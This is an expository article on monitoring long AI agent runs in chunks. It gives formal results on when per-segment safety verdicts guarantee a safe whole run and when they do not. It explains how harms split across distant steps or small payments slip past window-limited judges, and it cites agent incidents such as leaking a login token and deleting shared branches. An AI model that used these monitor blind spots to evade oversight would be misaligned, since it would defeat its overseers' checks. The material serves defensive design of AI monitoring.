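# Judging Long AI Agent Runs in Segments, and Harms That Only Appear in Total

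## Why long agent runs are judged in pieces, and four kinds of harm

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, querying databases, editing files or sending messages. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Anyone who deploys an agent wants to know whether a run was safe, or whether the next action would be. A person can read the whole record of a short run. Long runs go on for thousands of steps, and both people and automated checkers review them a piece at a time. This works well for some kinds of harm and badly for others, because a run can be unacceptable as a whole even when every piece of it is acceptable.

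### What a trajectory contains and how long it gets

A trajectory, or episode, is the full ordered record of one agent run. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the record contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (requests to outside software such as a command line or an email system), and the tools' outputs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes each step more formally as a triple of step type, input and output. It also stresses that steps interact, since the output of an early step becomes part of the input to later ones. An agent that reads a customer file at step 3 may still have the file's contents available when it writes an email at step 300.

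The record of an agent's run often has gaps. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 real sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both products log every session by default, but they store the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. A judge working from those logs can see the agent's actions and visible comments but not its reasoning.

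Most of those sessions were short, with a median of 25 tool calls, but the longest 1% contained 1,438 or more. Transcripts of coding agents now often exceed 500,000 tokens, which is several novels' worth of text. A token is a fragment averaging about three quarters of an English word. Agents doing other kinds of work also produce long transcripts. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 runs in which agents developed scientific research ideas, 98.5% of records exceed 64,000 tokens and 29.7% exceed 128,000.

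Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide across many sessions when to act. Someone has to define an episode for these agents, such as a day or a billing month, before it makes sense to ask whether the whole episode was safe.

### Why judges see pieces

A judge is the fixed rule, trained classifier, language model or person that gives a safety verdict. Many papers call it a "monitor" or "guardrail". A chunk is a run of consecutive steps, from one to several hundred, that a judge treats as one piece. The system's designer decides where each chunk starts and ends. For example, Claude Code's automatic checker treats a chain of commands joined on one line as one action, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

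One reason to judge long runs in pieces is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent's session nears this limit, its software replaces the earlier history with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of sessions. By the end of a long run, even the agent may no longer have the full record. Language models also miss more in long transcripts, even when the whole transcript fits in the judge's context window.

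Cost is a second reason, because repeatedly rereading a growing transcript gets expensive. If a run has 1,000 steps and each adds 1,800 tokens, close to the average in the *TraceLab* data, the finished transcript is 1.8 million tokens long. A judge that rereads everything so far before each new step reads about 900 million tokens, 500 times as many as a judge that reads the finished transcript once. Providers discount repeated text to roughly a tenth of the normal price, but rereading old history still made up 59.5% of the cost of running the agents in that dataset. A judge that also reread the history at each step would add another cost of the same kind.

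The remaining reason is timing. To stop a harmful action, a judge has to decide before the action runs, when the rest of the trajectory does not exist yet.

### Judging before the action and judging afterwards

Kaptein and colleagues treat timing as the most important choice in building such a system. A judge that intercepts each proposed action can prevent violations. They regard judging from logs, which can only detect violations, as a fallback, though sometimes it is the only option, for example when a company rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intercept actions.

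Claude Code's "auto mode" is a widely used example of judging actions before they run. File reads and other harmless operations on a fixed list go ahead automatically, as do edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to a classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at length and decides again. Anthropic reports that on 10,000 real tool calls, this second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%.

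Asking a person to approve each action also judges one step at a time, and does worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also tired, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

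A developer can judge a run both as it happens and afterward. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28.7-hour run in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. A judge deciding whether to allow step 40 can use steps 1 to 39 and the proposed action, but not the action's result or what the agent will do with it. A judge with the finished transcript could in principle use all of this, but it would be too late to prevent any of the actions.

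### Local verdicts, global verdicts and what it means to certify

A local verdict is a verdict on one step or chunk, and a global verdict is a verdict on the whole trajectory. Local verdicts certify global safety if every trajectory whose chunks all pass is safe as a whole. In symbols, if a trajectory τ consists of chunks c₁, …, cₖ, then for every τ the agent could produce:

(every one of c₁, …, cₖ passes) ⇒ τ is safe.

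The word "every" makes this standard demanding, because a judge fails it if even one unsafe trajectory has chunks that all pass, however rare that trajectory is. A judge can therefore do very well in tests and still certify nothing. A judge that flags every chunk meets the standard trivially, but the agent then gets no work done.

Several papers start from the observation that a run can be unsafe even when each step is safe. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACE* that benign behaviour at each step does not imply a safe trajectory. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines its subject as the case where every action is safe given its immediate context but the whole run violates a safety property. Both papers are right that this can happen, but for some harms, with suitable limits, safe steps do guarantee a safe run.

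*SafetyDrift* goes further and argues that judges working step by step cannot detect such cases at all, because they lack the context of the trajectory. That is true of a judge that receives only the current step, but a judge can rule on one step while also using information about earlier ones. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, a rule judges a single proposed action and may use the entire path up to that point. Claude Code's classifier is in between. It rules on one action and receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' outputs. Calling a judge "local" therefore doesn't specify how much information it receives, and how much it needs depends on the harm.

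### Four kinds of harm

Single-step harm is harm that a judge can recognise from one step alone. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agent overstepped, and in one of them the agent uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to a shared computing cluster. The harm is visible in that one command, so the length of the run doesn't matter as long as a judge looks at that step and recognises the harm.

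Budget harm occurs when many small costs add up to more than a limit. Typically, an agent gets stuck in a loop, retrying a failed request at a few cents per attempt until somebody notices the bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of overspending by agents from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. In the most expensive, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Because Khan searched for projects with this problem, the collection shows that overspending recurs across independently built software, but not how common it is. No single retry in such a loop is objectionable, and often the only way to single one out is to find the one that pushed the total over the limit.

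Combination harm occurs when several steps together cause a harm that none of them causes alone. For example, an agent may query an internal database and later email an outside address, both as part of its job. If the email contains the query results, confidential data has left the company. Unlike in a retry loop, this harm doesn't depend on how many times a step is repeated. One query and one email are enough, but even a hundred queries wouldn't cause it without an email. The steps may also be taken by different agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share information about pending deals. Even if each agent stays within its own permissions, a task passed between them can transfer that information.

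State-dependent harm occurs when the same action is acceptable or harmful depending on what happened earlier. Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, give the example of an agent preparing a marketing campaign for an online shop. Word for word the same, its last action can comply with company policy in one run and violate it in another where a required approval is missing or the draft has picked up restricted content. They also require the verdict on the last action to stay the same when two histories differ in wording or order but leave the same facts in place (who approved, what the draft contains, where it is going). If the verdict changes, they do not count the case as purely state-dependent.

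This kind of harm already accounts for much of what a deployed judge gets wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous, for example as a command that would overwrite shared code history. But it wrongly treated the user's request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, or their earlier approval of something similar, as permission for the action. The test set had only 52 actions, so the misses are few, but they suggest that giving a judge the earlier messages is not enough if it misreads what they authorise.

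One incident can belong to several of the four kinds. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A mass deletion looks dangerous in isolation, so a cautious judge would call it single-step harm. It is also state-dependent, because the same command would have been routine if the user had named those branches. The leaked database record is a combination of two steps, but it is equally fair to call it state-dependent, because the email became unacceptable once the agent had read the data. It is best to treat the kinds as descriptions of what a judge has to know, which the judge can often learn in more than one way.

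Hong and colleagues classify the same harms differently, by where the evidence lies: sparse (a few revealing steps among many harmless ones), delayed (consequences long after their cause) or compositional (steps that matter only together). Sparse evidence makes a harm hard to find, but judging in pieces can still work, since one leaked password in a thousand steps is visible in the chunk that contains it. Cong and colleagues make the related point that their cases are distinguished by where the signal is, not by how long the trajectory is, so even a two-step run can contain a combination harm.

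### A payments agent with a $9,000 limit

Budget harm is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers, and the agent may send at most $9,000 per episode. The company cuts each transcript into ten chunks. A judge reads one chunk at a time, remembers nothing from the others, and flags any transfer above $5,000. In one episode the agent makes three transfers of $3,100, in three different chunks:

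| Chunk | Transfer | Local verdict | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3,100 | pass | $3,100 |
| 5 | $3,100 | pass | $6,200 |
| 9 | $3,100 | pass | $9,300 |

The other seven chunks contain no transfers and also pass. The judge applied its rule correctly to all ten chunks, yet the episode is $300 over its limit. The rule also errs in the opposite direction, since it would flag an episode with a single transfer of $6,000, which is well within the limit. The overspend can also be described as a state-dependent harm, because the transfer in chunk 9 is identical to the one in chunk 2 and is a violation only because $6,200 had already been spent. The judge could have caught it if it had been given that total.

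Both sorts of limit exist in commercial products. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that Coinbase's wallets for agents can limit both spending per session and the size of single transactions. Amazon's cloud service requires the spending limits for an agent's payment session to include a maximum amount, according to AWS's *SessionLimits* documentation. A session cap works because software keeps a running total of the payments. There may be no such total for leaked data or a misread approval, so a judge that receives one chunk at a time needs other information to judge by.

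The company could lower the $5,000 threshold, restrict how many transfers a chunk may contain, or tell the judge what earlier chunks had spent. To know whether any of these changes is enough, we need to know more generally when approving every chunk ensures that the whole run is safe. That depends on the kind of harm, the limits, and the information passed between chunks.

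## When safe segments guarantee a safe whole

The simplest judge to analyse receives each chunk without any information from the others. Suppose it also never makes a mistake, so it passes a chunk exactly when the chunk meets the local rule. Real judges make many mistakes, but if a perfect judge passes an unsafe run, the cause must be the rule or how the designer divided the transcript, and a more capable judge wouldn't help.

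Certification needs a proof because it covers every possible trajectory. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) make this point about the sandboxes that confine agents during tests. Each passed test settles only one case, and tests of real software never cover every case. The proofs for segments are short, however.

### Harm that a single step shows

Suppose a run contains a step that a judge can recognise as harmful from that step alone. The chunks together include every step, so at least one chunk contains the harmful step, and the judge flags that chunk. Therefore, if every chunk passes, the run contains no such step, wherever the chunks begin and end.

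The proof fails if the judge reads only a sample of the chunks, or if the chunks leave out the part of a step where the harm would show, such as a tool's output. It also fails if the judge needs information from outside a step to recognise the harm in it. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model's tool calls against contracts, which specify what must hold before and after each call. It defines a trajectory as safe when every step is safe, so certifying every step certifies the trajectory by definition. But each check uses a state shared by all the steps, so the verdict on one call can depend on anything that earlier calls recorded there. A judge that sees only the current chunk couldn't carry out these checks.

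### Harm within a short span

Some combination harms take only a few steps. Suppose an agent queries a confidential database at step 18 and emails the results to an outside address at step 22. If the chunks are 20 steps long and don't overlap, the query is in the first chunk and the email is in the second, and both chunks pass. Overlapping chunks solve this problem.

If each chunk has L steps and shares its last o steps with the next, a new chunk starts every L − o steps. The span of a harmful pattern is the number of steps from its first to its last, inclusive. Any pattern with a span of at most o + 1 then fits entirely within at least one chunk.

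To see why, take a pattern that starts at step a, and find the last chunk that starts at or before a. Call that chunk's first step s. The next chunk starts at step s + L − o, which comes after a, so a is at most s + L − o − 1. The pattern ends at most o steps after a, and so no later than step s + L − 1, which is the last step of the chunk. (If there is no next chunk, this one runs to the end of the trajectory and contains the pattern anyway.)

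The bound is exact, because a pattern with a span of o + 2 may not fit in any chunk. Such a pattern can start at step s + L − o − 1 and end at step s + L. The chunk that starts at step s ends one step too early to contain it, and the next chunk starts one step too late.

When chunks of L steps overlap by o steps, each chunk after the first contains only L − o new steps, so the judge reads about L/(L − o) times as many steps as the trajectory contains. With L = 20 and o = 5, every span of up to six consecutive steps falls within a single chunk, and the judge reads about 1.33 times as many steps as it would without overlap. A 1,000-step run needs 67 chunks instead of 50.

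| Chunk length (L) | Overlap (o) | Longest span covered | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 step | 1.00× |
| 20 | 5 | 6 steps | 1.33× |
| 20 | 10 | 11 steps | 2.00× |
| 20 | 19 | 20 steps | 20.00× |
| 200 | 100 | 101 steps | 2.00× |

The first row repeats the single-step result. The last row shows that, with a perfect judge, longer chunks cover long spans more efficiently. Real judges miss more in longer texts, so designers can't just choose the longest chunk that fits.

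Checking short chunks does not work when the steps that together cause harm are far apart. If an agent reads a customer file at step 3 and emails it at step 300, only a chunk of at least 298 steps can contain both.

Kupferman, Lustig and Vardi (2006), in *On locally checkable properties*, call a property k-checkable if there is a fixed list of allowed k-step stretches such that a run has the property exactly when every stretch of k consecutive steps in it is on the list. Software that enforces such a property during a run needs to remember only the last k steps.

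Kupferman points out in *Variations on Safety* (2014) that designers can often make a requirement checkable by adding a fixed time limit. For example, checking that the user approved each deletion can depend on a message from any earlier point in the run. If the approval must come within the ten steps before the deletion, the segments need to overlap by only ten steps, but the agent has to ask again if an approval expires before the deletion.

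### Costs that add up

For budget harm, suppose a run has K chunks that don't overlap, so that each payment counts once. Let cᵢ be the amount the agent spends in chunk i, bᵢ the fixed limit for that chunk, and B the budget for the whole run. If the limits sum to no more than the budget and every chunk passes, then

c₁ + … + c_K ≤ b₁ + … + b_K ≤ B,

and the run is within budget. Local verdicts certify the total.

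This condition is also necessary if the agent can reach the limit in every chunk of the same run. When the limits sum to more than B, a run that reaches all of them passes every check and still overspends. If the agent can't reach some of the limits, perhaps because its payment software allows only one small transfer an hour, looser limits may be enough. In either case, the largest total that a passing run can reach must fit within the budget.

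The payments agent with a $9,000 budget shows how strict this is. Its judge flagged single transfers above $5,000, which doesn't limit the total for a chunk, because a chunk can contain any number of transfers. Even with one transfer per chunk, ten transfers of $5,000 would pass and total $50,000. To guarantee that ten chunks stay within the budget, equal limits can be at most $900 per chunk. These limits would have caught the overspending run, but they would also forbid a single $1,000 payment even if the agent spent nothing else. Unequal limits, such as $4,500 for two of the chunks and nothing for the rest, allow larger payments only if the company knows in advance when they will be due. Limits that adjust to past spending block fewer acceptable payments, but they require information from earlier chunks.

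If a run can have any number of chunks, no fixed positive limit per chunk can guarantee that the total stays within budget. With a limit of b per chunk, any run of more than B/b chunks can exceed the budget B. At $100 per chunk, 91 chunks can spend $9,100. A company that runs an always-on agent therefore has to end the episode at some point or change the limits.

Limits that shrink on a schedule work in theory. If the first chunk may use half the budget, the second a quarter, and so on, the sum never exceeds $9,000. But the tenth chunk's limit is then $8.79, and the judge needs the chunk's number, which is itself information about the past.

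The same arithmetic applies to things other than money. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates capacity in a 5G phone network. The agent can lower the priority of the emergency services' share in small steps that each pass a local check, but the network then fails to restore their service within the legally required time. The paper concludes that assurance has to cover the whole execution instead of individual decisions. I think this is right when the checks limit only the size of each change. But if the total loss is just the sum of the individual losses, limiting both the size and the number of changes would also work.

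### Prefixes and windows

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) provides a precise vocabulary for this sort of problem. It treats a property as the set of all program executions that have it. Informally, a safety property is that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a point i such that every continuation of σ's first i states is also outside P. A violation therefore occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

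Alpern and Schneider define safety for infinite executions, but most agent runs end. In *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words*, Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta (2025) adapt the definition to finite sequences and prove that safety properties are then exactly the prefix-closed ones, meaning that every initial part of an acceptable run is also acceptable.

"Spend at most $9,000" is a safety property because a run that ends within the limit was within it all along. It isn't one if refunds count and only the final total matters, because an acceptable run may have been at $9,300 halfway through. "Tell the user what you changed" isn't a safety property either, because an agent that hasn't done this yet can still do it before the run ends. The technical term is therefore narrower than the everyday word "safe", and it excludes some things people want from an agent.

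A violation of a safety property always shows in some finite prefix of the run, meaning the steps from the first up to some point, but it may not show in any window of fixed length. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-served, which a system violates by serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting. The earlier request may have arrived thousands of steps before. Similarly, the payments agent's violation shows in the prefix that ends with the third transfer, but not in any single chunk.

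A judge with memory doesn't have to reread the prefix each time. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, describe automata that read an execution one state at a time, update an internal state, and reject as soon as they have no permitted move. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies a similar idea to gates, which are software that blocks an agent's tool calls. Given a fixed set of facts it can test, a gate can enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable prefixes its memory can recognise. For example, a gate that can count can enforce spending limits.

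No single window length is enough for every safety property, even if the judge's window slides forward one step at a time. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves that for every k of at least 2, there is a safety property that a controller can enforce by looking at the last k states but not from only the last k − 1.

Memory also lets step-by-step checks rule out long-range harm. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a statement about the current state that is true at the start, that no step makes false, and that rules out a violation. For example, if the payment software refuses any transfer that would bring total spending above $9,000, then "the total spent so far is at most $9,000" is an invariant. By induction, it holds after every step. *ToolGate* relies on the same argument for its shared state. Each check concerns a single step, but it compares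 that step with a running record that a judge without memory doesn't have.

### What windows of fixed length can decide

The mathematicians Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert studied which patterns can be detected by checking only short windows of a sequence. These patterns are now called locally testable languages, where a language is a set of sequences of symbols. For agents, each symbol could stand for a type of step, such as a query, an approval or a deletion. *On Separation by Locally Testable and Locally Threshold Testable Languages* (Place, van Rooijen and Zeitoun, 2013) explains that a language is locally testable if membership depends only on which stretches of symbols, up to some fixed length, the sequence contains, starts with and ends with.

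*Sublinear-Time Language Recognition and Decision by One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (Modanese, 2019) describes the scanner, the machine that most resembles a judge without memory. A scanner applies one fixed test to every window of k symbols, keeps no memory, and accepts only if every window passes. Scanners decide a smaller class, the strictly locally testable languages. A judge whose chunks overlap by o steps can do anything a scanner with windows of o + 1 steps can.

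*Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy* (Rogers and Pullum, 2011) studies which sound patterns people and other animals can recognise, and gives a test that works equally well for agents. If two acceptable sequences contain the same stretch of k − 1 symbols, we can form a new sequence by joining the first, up to the end of that stretch, to whatever follows the stretch in the second. Every window of k symbols in the new sequence already occurs in one of the originals, so a scanner that accepts both originals must accept the new sequence.

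For example, suppose an agent saves query results in a file called report.txt. In one run, it saves confidential records there, takes k − 1 harmless steps and stops. In another, it starts with a harmless report.txt, takes the same k − 1 steps and emails the file to a client. Both runs are safe. The spliced run joins the start of the first to the end of the second, so the agent saves the confidential records, takes the harmless steps and emails the file, which leaks the records. No judge with windows of k steps can pass the first two runs and flag the third. The same construction works for every k, so a judge with longer windows still fails when enough harmless steps separate the save from the email.

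A judge could still certify safety here by flagging every email with an attachment, but by this argument, no rule that certifies safety can also let both harmless runs through.

A judge can decide more if it may combine what it found in different windows, though its chunk verdicts are then no longer independent. Rogers and Pullum describe a series of increasingly powerful classes, shown here with examples from agent runs:

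| What the judge may use | A rule it can decide | A rule it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each window is on an allowed list (strictly locally testable) | No deletion directly after a failed backup | At least one approval somewhere |
| Which windows occurred (locally testable) | At least one approval somewhere | Exactly one payment |
| How often each window occurred, up to some threshold (locally threshold testable) | Exactly one payment | An approval before any deletion |

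The proofs for the last column all use padding. The first example compares a run with one payment to a run with two, with k copies of the same harmless step before, between and after the payments. Both runs contain exactly the same set of windows of length k, so a judge that knows only which windows occurred can't tell them apart, but one that counts the windows can. The second example compares a run where an approval comes before a deletion to one where the deletion comes first, padded in the same way. Every window occurs equally often in both, so counting doesn't distinguish them. A judge that counts windows can therefore check a budget on the number of payments, but it will miss some state-dependent harms even if it counts every short window perfectly.

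### Safe parts with an unsafe union

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) uses a theorem to make a similar point about the parts of a system, without reference to time. The paper models a system as a set of capabilities, such as searching a database or sending an email, with rules for how some capabilities lead to others. The important rules are AND-dependencies, in which several capabilities together provide a new one that none provides alone. In Spera's example of a travel-booking system, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, the flight results and the hotel results together.

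The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set obtained by starting from A and applying the rules until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden capabilities. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

In Spera's counterexample, two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, together give a third, f, which is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ can't obtain f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two can if they pool their capabilities. For instance, u₁ might be access to confidential records, u₂ the ability to email outsiders, and f the ability to leak the records.

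Spera says that pairwise models miss this failure. These models are graphs in which each arrow runs from a single capability to another and means that the first is sufficient for the second, so any path to f starts from a single capability. If the union of two sets can reach f, a set containing that starting capability can already reach f by itself and isn't safe. The union of two safe sets is therefore always safe in such a graph, and the model cannot represent the danger unless someone adds an artificial node for the combination.

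A check that looks at two capabilities jointly would catch the counterexample, but it would miss a rule that needs three, since every pair of them is safe. In general, if a harm needs m capabilities, checking every group of m − 1 is not enough.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians and security researchers have long known that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. Spera adds a formulation for AI agents and some evidence that AND-dependencies are common in their work. These dependencies appear in 42.6% of 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks of tasks that use several tools. The figure doesn't show how often they lead to harm, and most are probably as harmless as the one for travel prices.

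Some local rules guarantee that safe components remain safe when combined. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that validating components separately and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully people design the components. The theorem shows only that safe sets can have an unsafe union. Suppose a company chooses one safe set of capabilities and gives every component only capabilities from that set. The union then stays inside the set, and Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. "Any component may read the records, and none may email outsiders" is a rule of this kind. It corresponds to fixed spending limits that sum to no more than the budget, and is similarly restrictive.

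The theorem is about components and agents, so applying it to segments of a single run takes some extra assumptions. Let Aᵢ be everything the agent gains in segment i, including access and information, and suppose the judge checks whether Aᵢ alone could lead to something forbidden. The theorem then implies that every Aᵢ can be safe while their union is not, provided that the agent keeps what it gains. Spera's model assumes that a capability stays available once the system has it. This is usually realistic for saved files, but less so for a login that expires or for text that disappears when the agent's software replaces old history with a summary.

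We also have to assume that order and repetition don't matter, since a union of sets records neither. So the theorem fits the leaked records well, but it is a poor model of overspending or of a deletion that needed prior approval. In Spera's framework, an agent is "unsafe" if it can reach a forbidden outcome, whether or not it ever does. An agent that has read the records and later gains access to email counts as unsafe before it has sent anything. That may be the right standard for a judge that has to block actions in advance, but someone reviewing finished runs would probably want to know whether the agent sent the email.

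### A formal definition for conversations

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the gap between local and global verdicts for conversations with a language model. Each step is a turn, consisting of a user's message and the model's reply. One of their examples is a user who asks for harmless facts about a person over many turns, until the answers together are enough to identify that person. They call this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation. A session S = (t₁, …, tₙ) exhibits it if three conditions hold:

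1. The session as a whole violates a policy, written y(S) = 1.
2. Every turn looks low-risk by itself: maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, where g gives each turn a score between 0 and 1 using that turn alone, and τ is the turn threshold.
3. The history reveals the risk: there is a scoring function G such that maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, where G uses the current turn and all earlier ones, and θ is the session threshold.

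In the terms used above, g uses a window of one turn and G uses a prefix. Of the five types that Mishra and colleagues list, splitting a prohibited request into innocent-looking questions and building a profile from harmless facts are both combination harms. Planting false instructions early in a conversation is closer to state-dependent harm, because those instructions make later replies go wrong.

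The second condition depends on how accurate g is. If g scores a plainly dangerous reply as safe, the session can satisfy the definition even though no harm accumulated across replies. An accurate g rules this out, but anyone who counts such sessions with a real scorer will mix the scorer's mistakes with cases where safe replies add up to a harmful session.

Taken literally, the third condition rules out almost nothing, because a function that gives every turn the maximum score satisfies it. To be useful, it must also require G to keep harmless sessions below θ. The definition then covers only harm that can be detected from the history. Suppose an account's owner and an impostor each ask a company's chatbot for the same account details in the same words. If the two transcripts are identical, no function of the transcript can score the impostor's session above θ and the owner's below it.

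## Turning an episode's limit into limits on single steps

Fixed limits on each chunk can keep a run within its budget, but they block many acceptable payments. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have developed several less wasteful ways to turn a limit on a whole episode into limits on its steps. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, and safe reinforcement learning also limits a separate cost. Most of the experiments use simulated robots and cars, but much of the mathematics applies to any agent whose costs add up over its steps.

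### A reward, a cost and a budget

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step h, the agent is in a state sₕ and takes an action aₕ, which earns a reward r(sₕ, aₕ) and incurs a cost c(sₕ, aₕ). Chance may affect the next state, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. If an episode runs from step 0 to step H with a budget B, and rₕ and cₕ are the reward and cost at step h, the problem is to find the policy that

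maximises E_π[r₀ + … + r_H] subject to E_π[c₀ + … + c_H] ≤ B.

Here E_π is the average over all episodes that could occur under π. For the payments agent, the reward might be the number of invoices paid on time, and the cost might be the number of dollars sent. Because the reward and cost are separate, nobody has to decide how many paid invoices would justify going $1,000 over the limit.

### Three different promises

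The constraint in this formula is only one way to limit a cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, of which three matter most here:

| Promise | Formula |
|---|---|
| The average cost is within budget | E_π[c₀ + … + c_H] ≤ B |
| The cost is within budget in every episode | P_π(c₀ + … + c_H ≤ B) = 1 |
| Every step is under a limit | P_π(cₕ ≤ ξₕ) = 1 for every step h |

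P_π is the probability under policy π, and ξₕ is the limit for step h. Strictly speaking, "every episode" means with probability one.

Individual episodes can go far over budget even when the average stays within it. If 99 episodes cost nothing and one costs 100 times the budget B, the average is still B. For the payments agent, that would be one run sending $900,000. When costs can't be negative, an average of B means that at most one episode in k can cost k times the budget or more, so this example is the worst case for an overrun that happens once in 100 episodes.

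If every episode stays within the budget B, the average does too. Limits on single steps keep every episode within budget if they add up to no more than B, as fixed limits on chunks do.

Average limits are popular because they are convenient. A designer can multiply the cost by some weight, subtract it from the reward, and then use an ordinary learning algorithm. If the agent's average cost exceeds the limit, the designer or the algorithm raises the weight. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this approach, known as the Lagrangian method, makes the policy safe only once training has converged. Until then, the agent may act under policies that exceed even the average limit.

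Experiments also show the difference between these guarantees. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, in a version of the task where better balancing tended to incur more safety cost. Two standard methods for average limits met the limit on average by staying under it from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. The environment had no randomness after the start, so the excesses weren't due to bad luck during the episode.

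*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) aims to keep every trajectory within the limit, because a single violation can be catastrophic in some uses. Its method learns from recorded trajectories, gives zero probability to those over budget, and favours those with high rewards among the rest. This makes it easy to change the budget at run time, which matters in one of the paper's applications, an advertising system that serves many advertisers with different budgets. But the method doesn't divide the budget among steps, and a judge that rules on one action at a time needs a limit for that action.

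### The remaining budget

Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the whole episode is equivalent to a limit on each step, if the step limits can depend on past costs. The remaining budget before step h is

ηₕ = B − (c₀ + … + cₕ₋₁), with η₀ = B.

The equivalence is

c₀ + … + c_H ≤ B ⇔ cₕ ≤ ηₕ for every step h.

To prove it from left to right, suppose the whole episode costs at most B. Since no cost is negative, the costs up to and including any step h also sum to at most B. Subtracting the costs before step h from both sides gives cₕ ≤ ηₕ. From right to left, the condition at the last step is c_H ≤ B − (c₀ + … + c_H₋₁), which rearranges to the limit on the whole episode. (The lemma as printed in the survey omits the last step's cost from the sum, but the proof includes it.)

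A judge that applies this rule to the payments agent refuses the third transfer:

| Chunk | Transfer | Left before | Verdict | Left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3,100 | $9,000 | pass | $5,900 |
| 5 | $3,100 | $5,900 | pass | $2,800 |
| 9 | $3,100 | $2,800 | refuse | $2,800 |

The rule would also allow a single transfer of $6,000, which the original threshold of $5,000 flagged. It allows every sequence of payments that stays within the limit and stops every other sequence at the payment that would exceed the limit. The judge still rules on one transfer at a time and needs only a single number from earlier chunks.

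Wachi and colleagues state the result for discounted costs, where a cost at step h is multiplied by γʰ, with γ below 1. Discounting is convenient in theory but wrong for a spending cap, because with γ = 0.99, a $9,000 payment at step 300 would count as about $441. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for the safety cost in all their experiments with their own method, so the limit applies to the ordinary sum of costs.

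### What the equivalence assumes

The proof from left to right assumes that costs are never negative, so it fails when refunds are possible. Suppose the agent plans to send $5,000, then another $5,000, and would then receive a $3,000 refund. The net cost would be $7,000, which is acceptable if only the final total matters, but the judge refuses the second payment because only $4,000 is left. The proof from right to left doesn't need the assumption, so even with refunds the rule keeps the final total within budget, though it also blocks some acceptable runs.

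The judge also needs the running total. If two agents share a budget with $2,800 left and each submits a $2,500 transfer at the same moment, both transfers can pass. Payment software can prevent this by deducting the amount from the budget when it approves a transfer, before the money moves.

Finally, the judge has to know how much of the limit an action will use before the agent takes it. The amount of a transfer is known in advance, but the price of a call to a language model billed by reply length is not. For such a call, the judge can deduct an upper bound, such as the price of the longest allowed reply, and return the difference afterwards. For leaked information or a misread approval, someone first has to define a measure of harm or learn one from data.

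### Why limits on averages depend on the policy

A similar equivalence holds for an average budget. Wachi and colleagues take the average of both sides, so that the condition for each step becomes

E_π[cₕ] ≤ E_π[ηₕ] = B − E_π[c₀ + … + cₕ₋₁].

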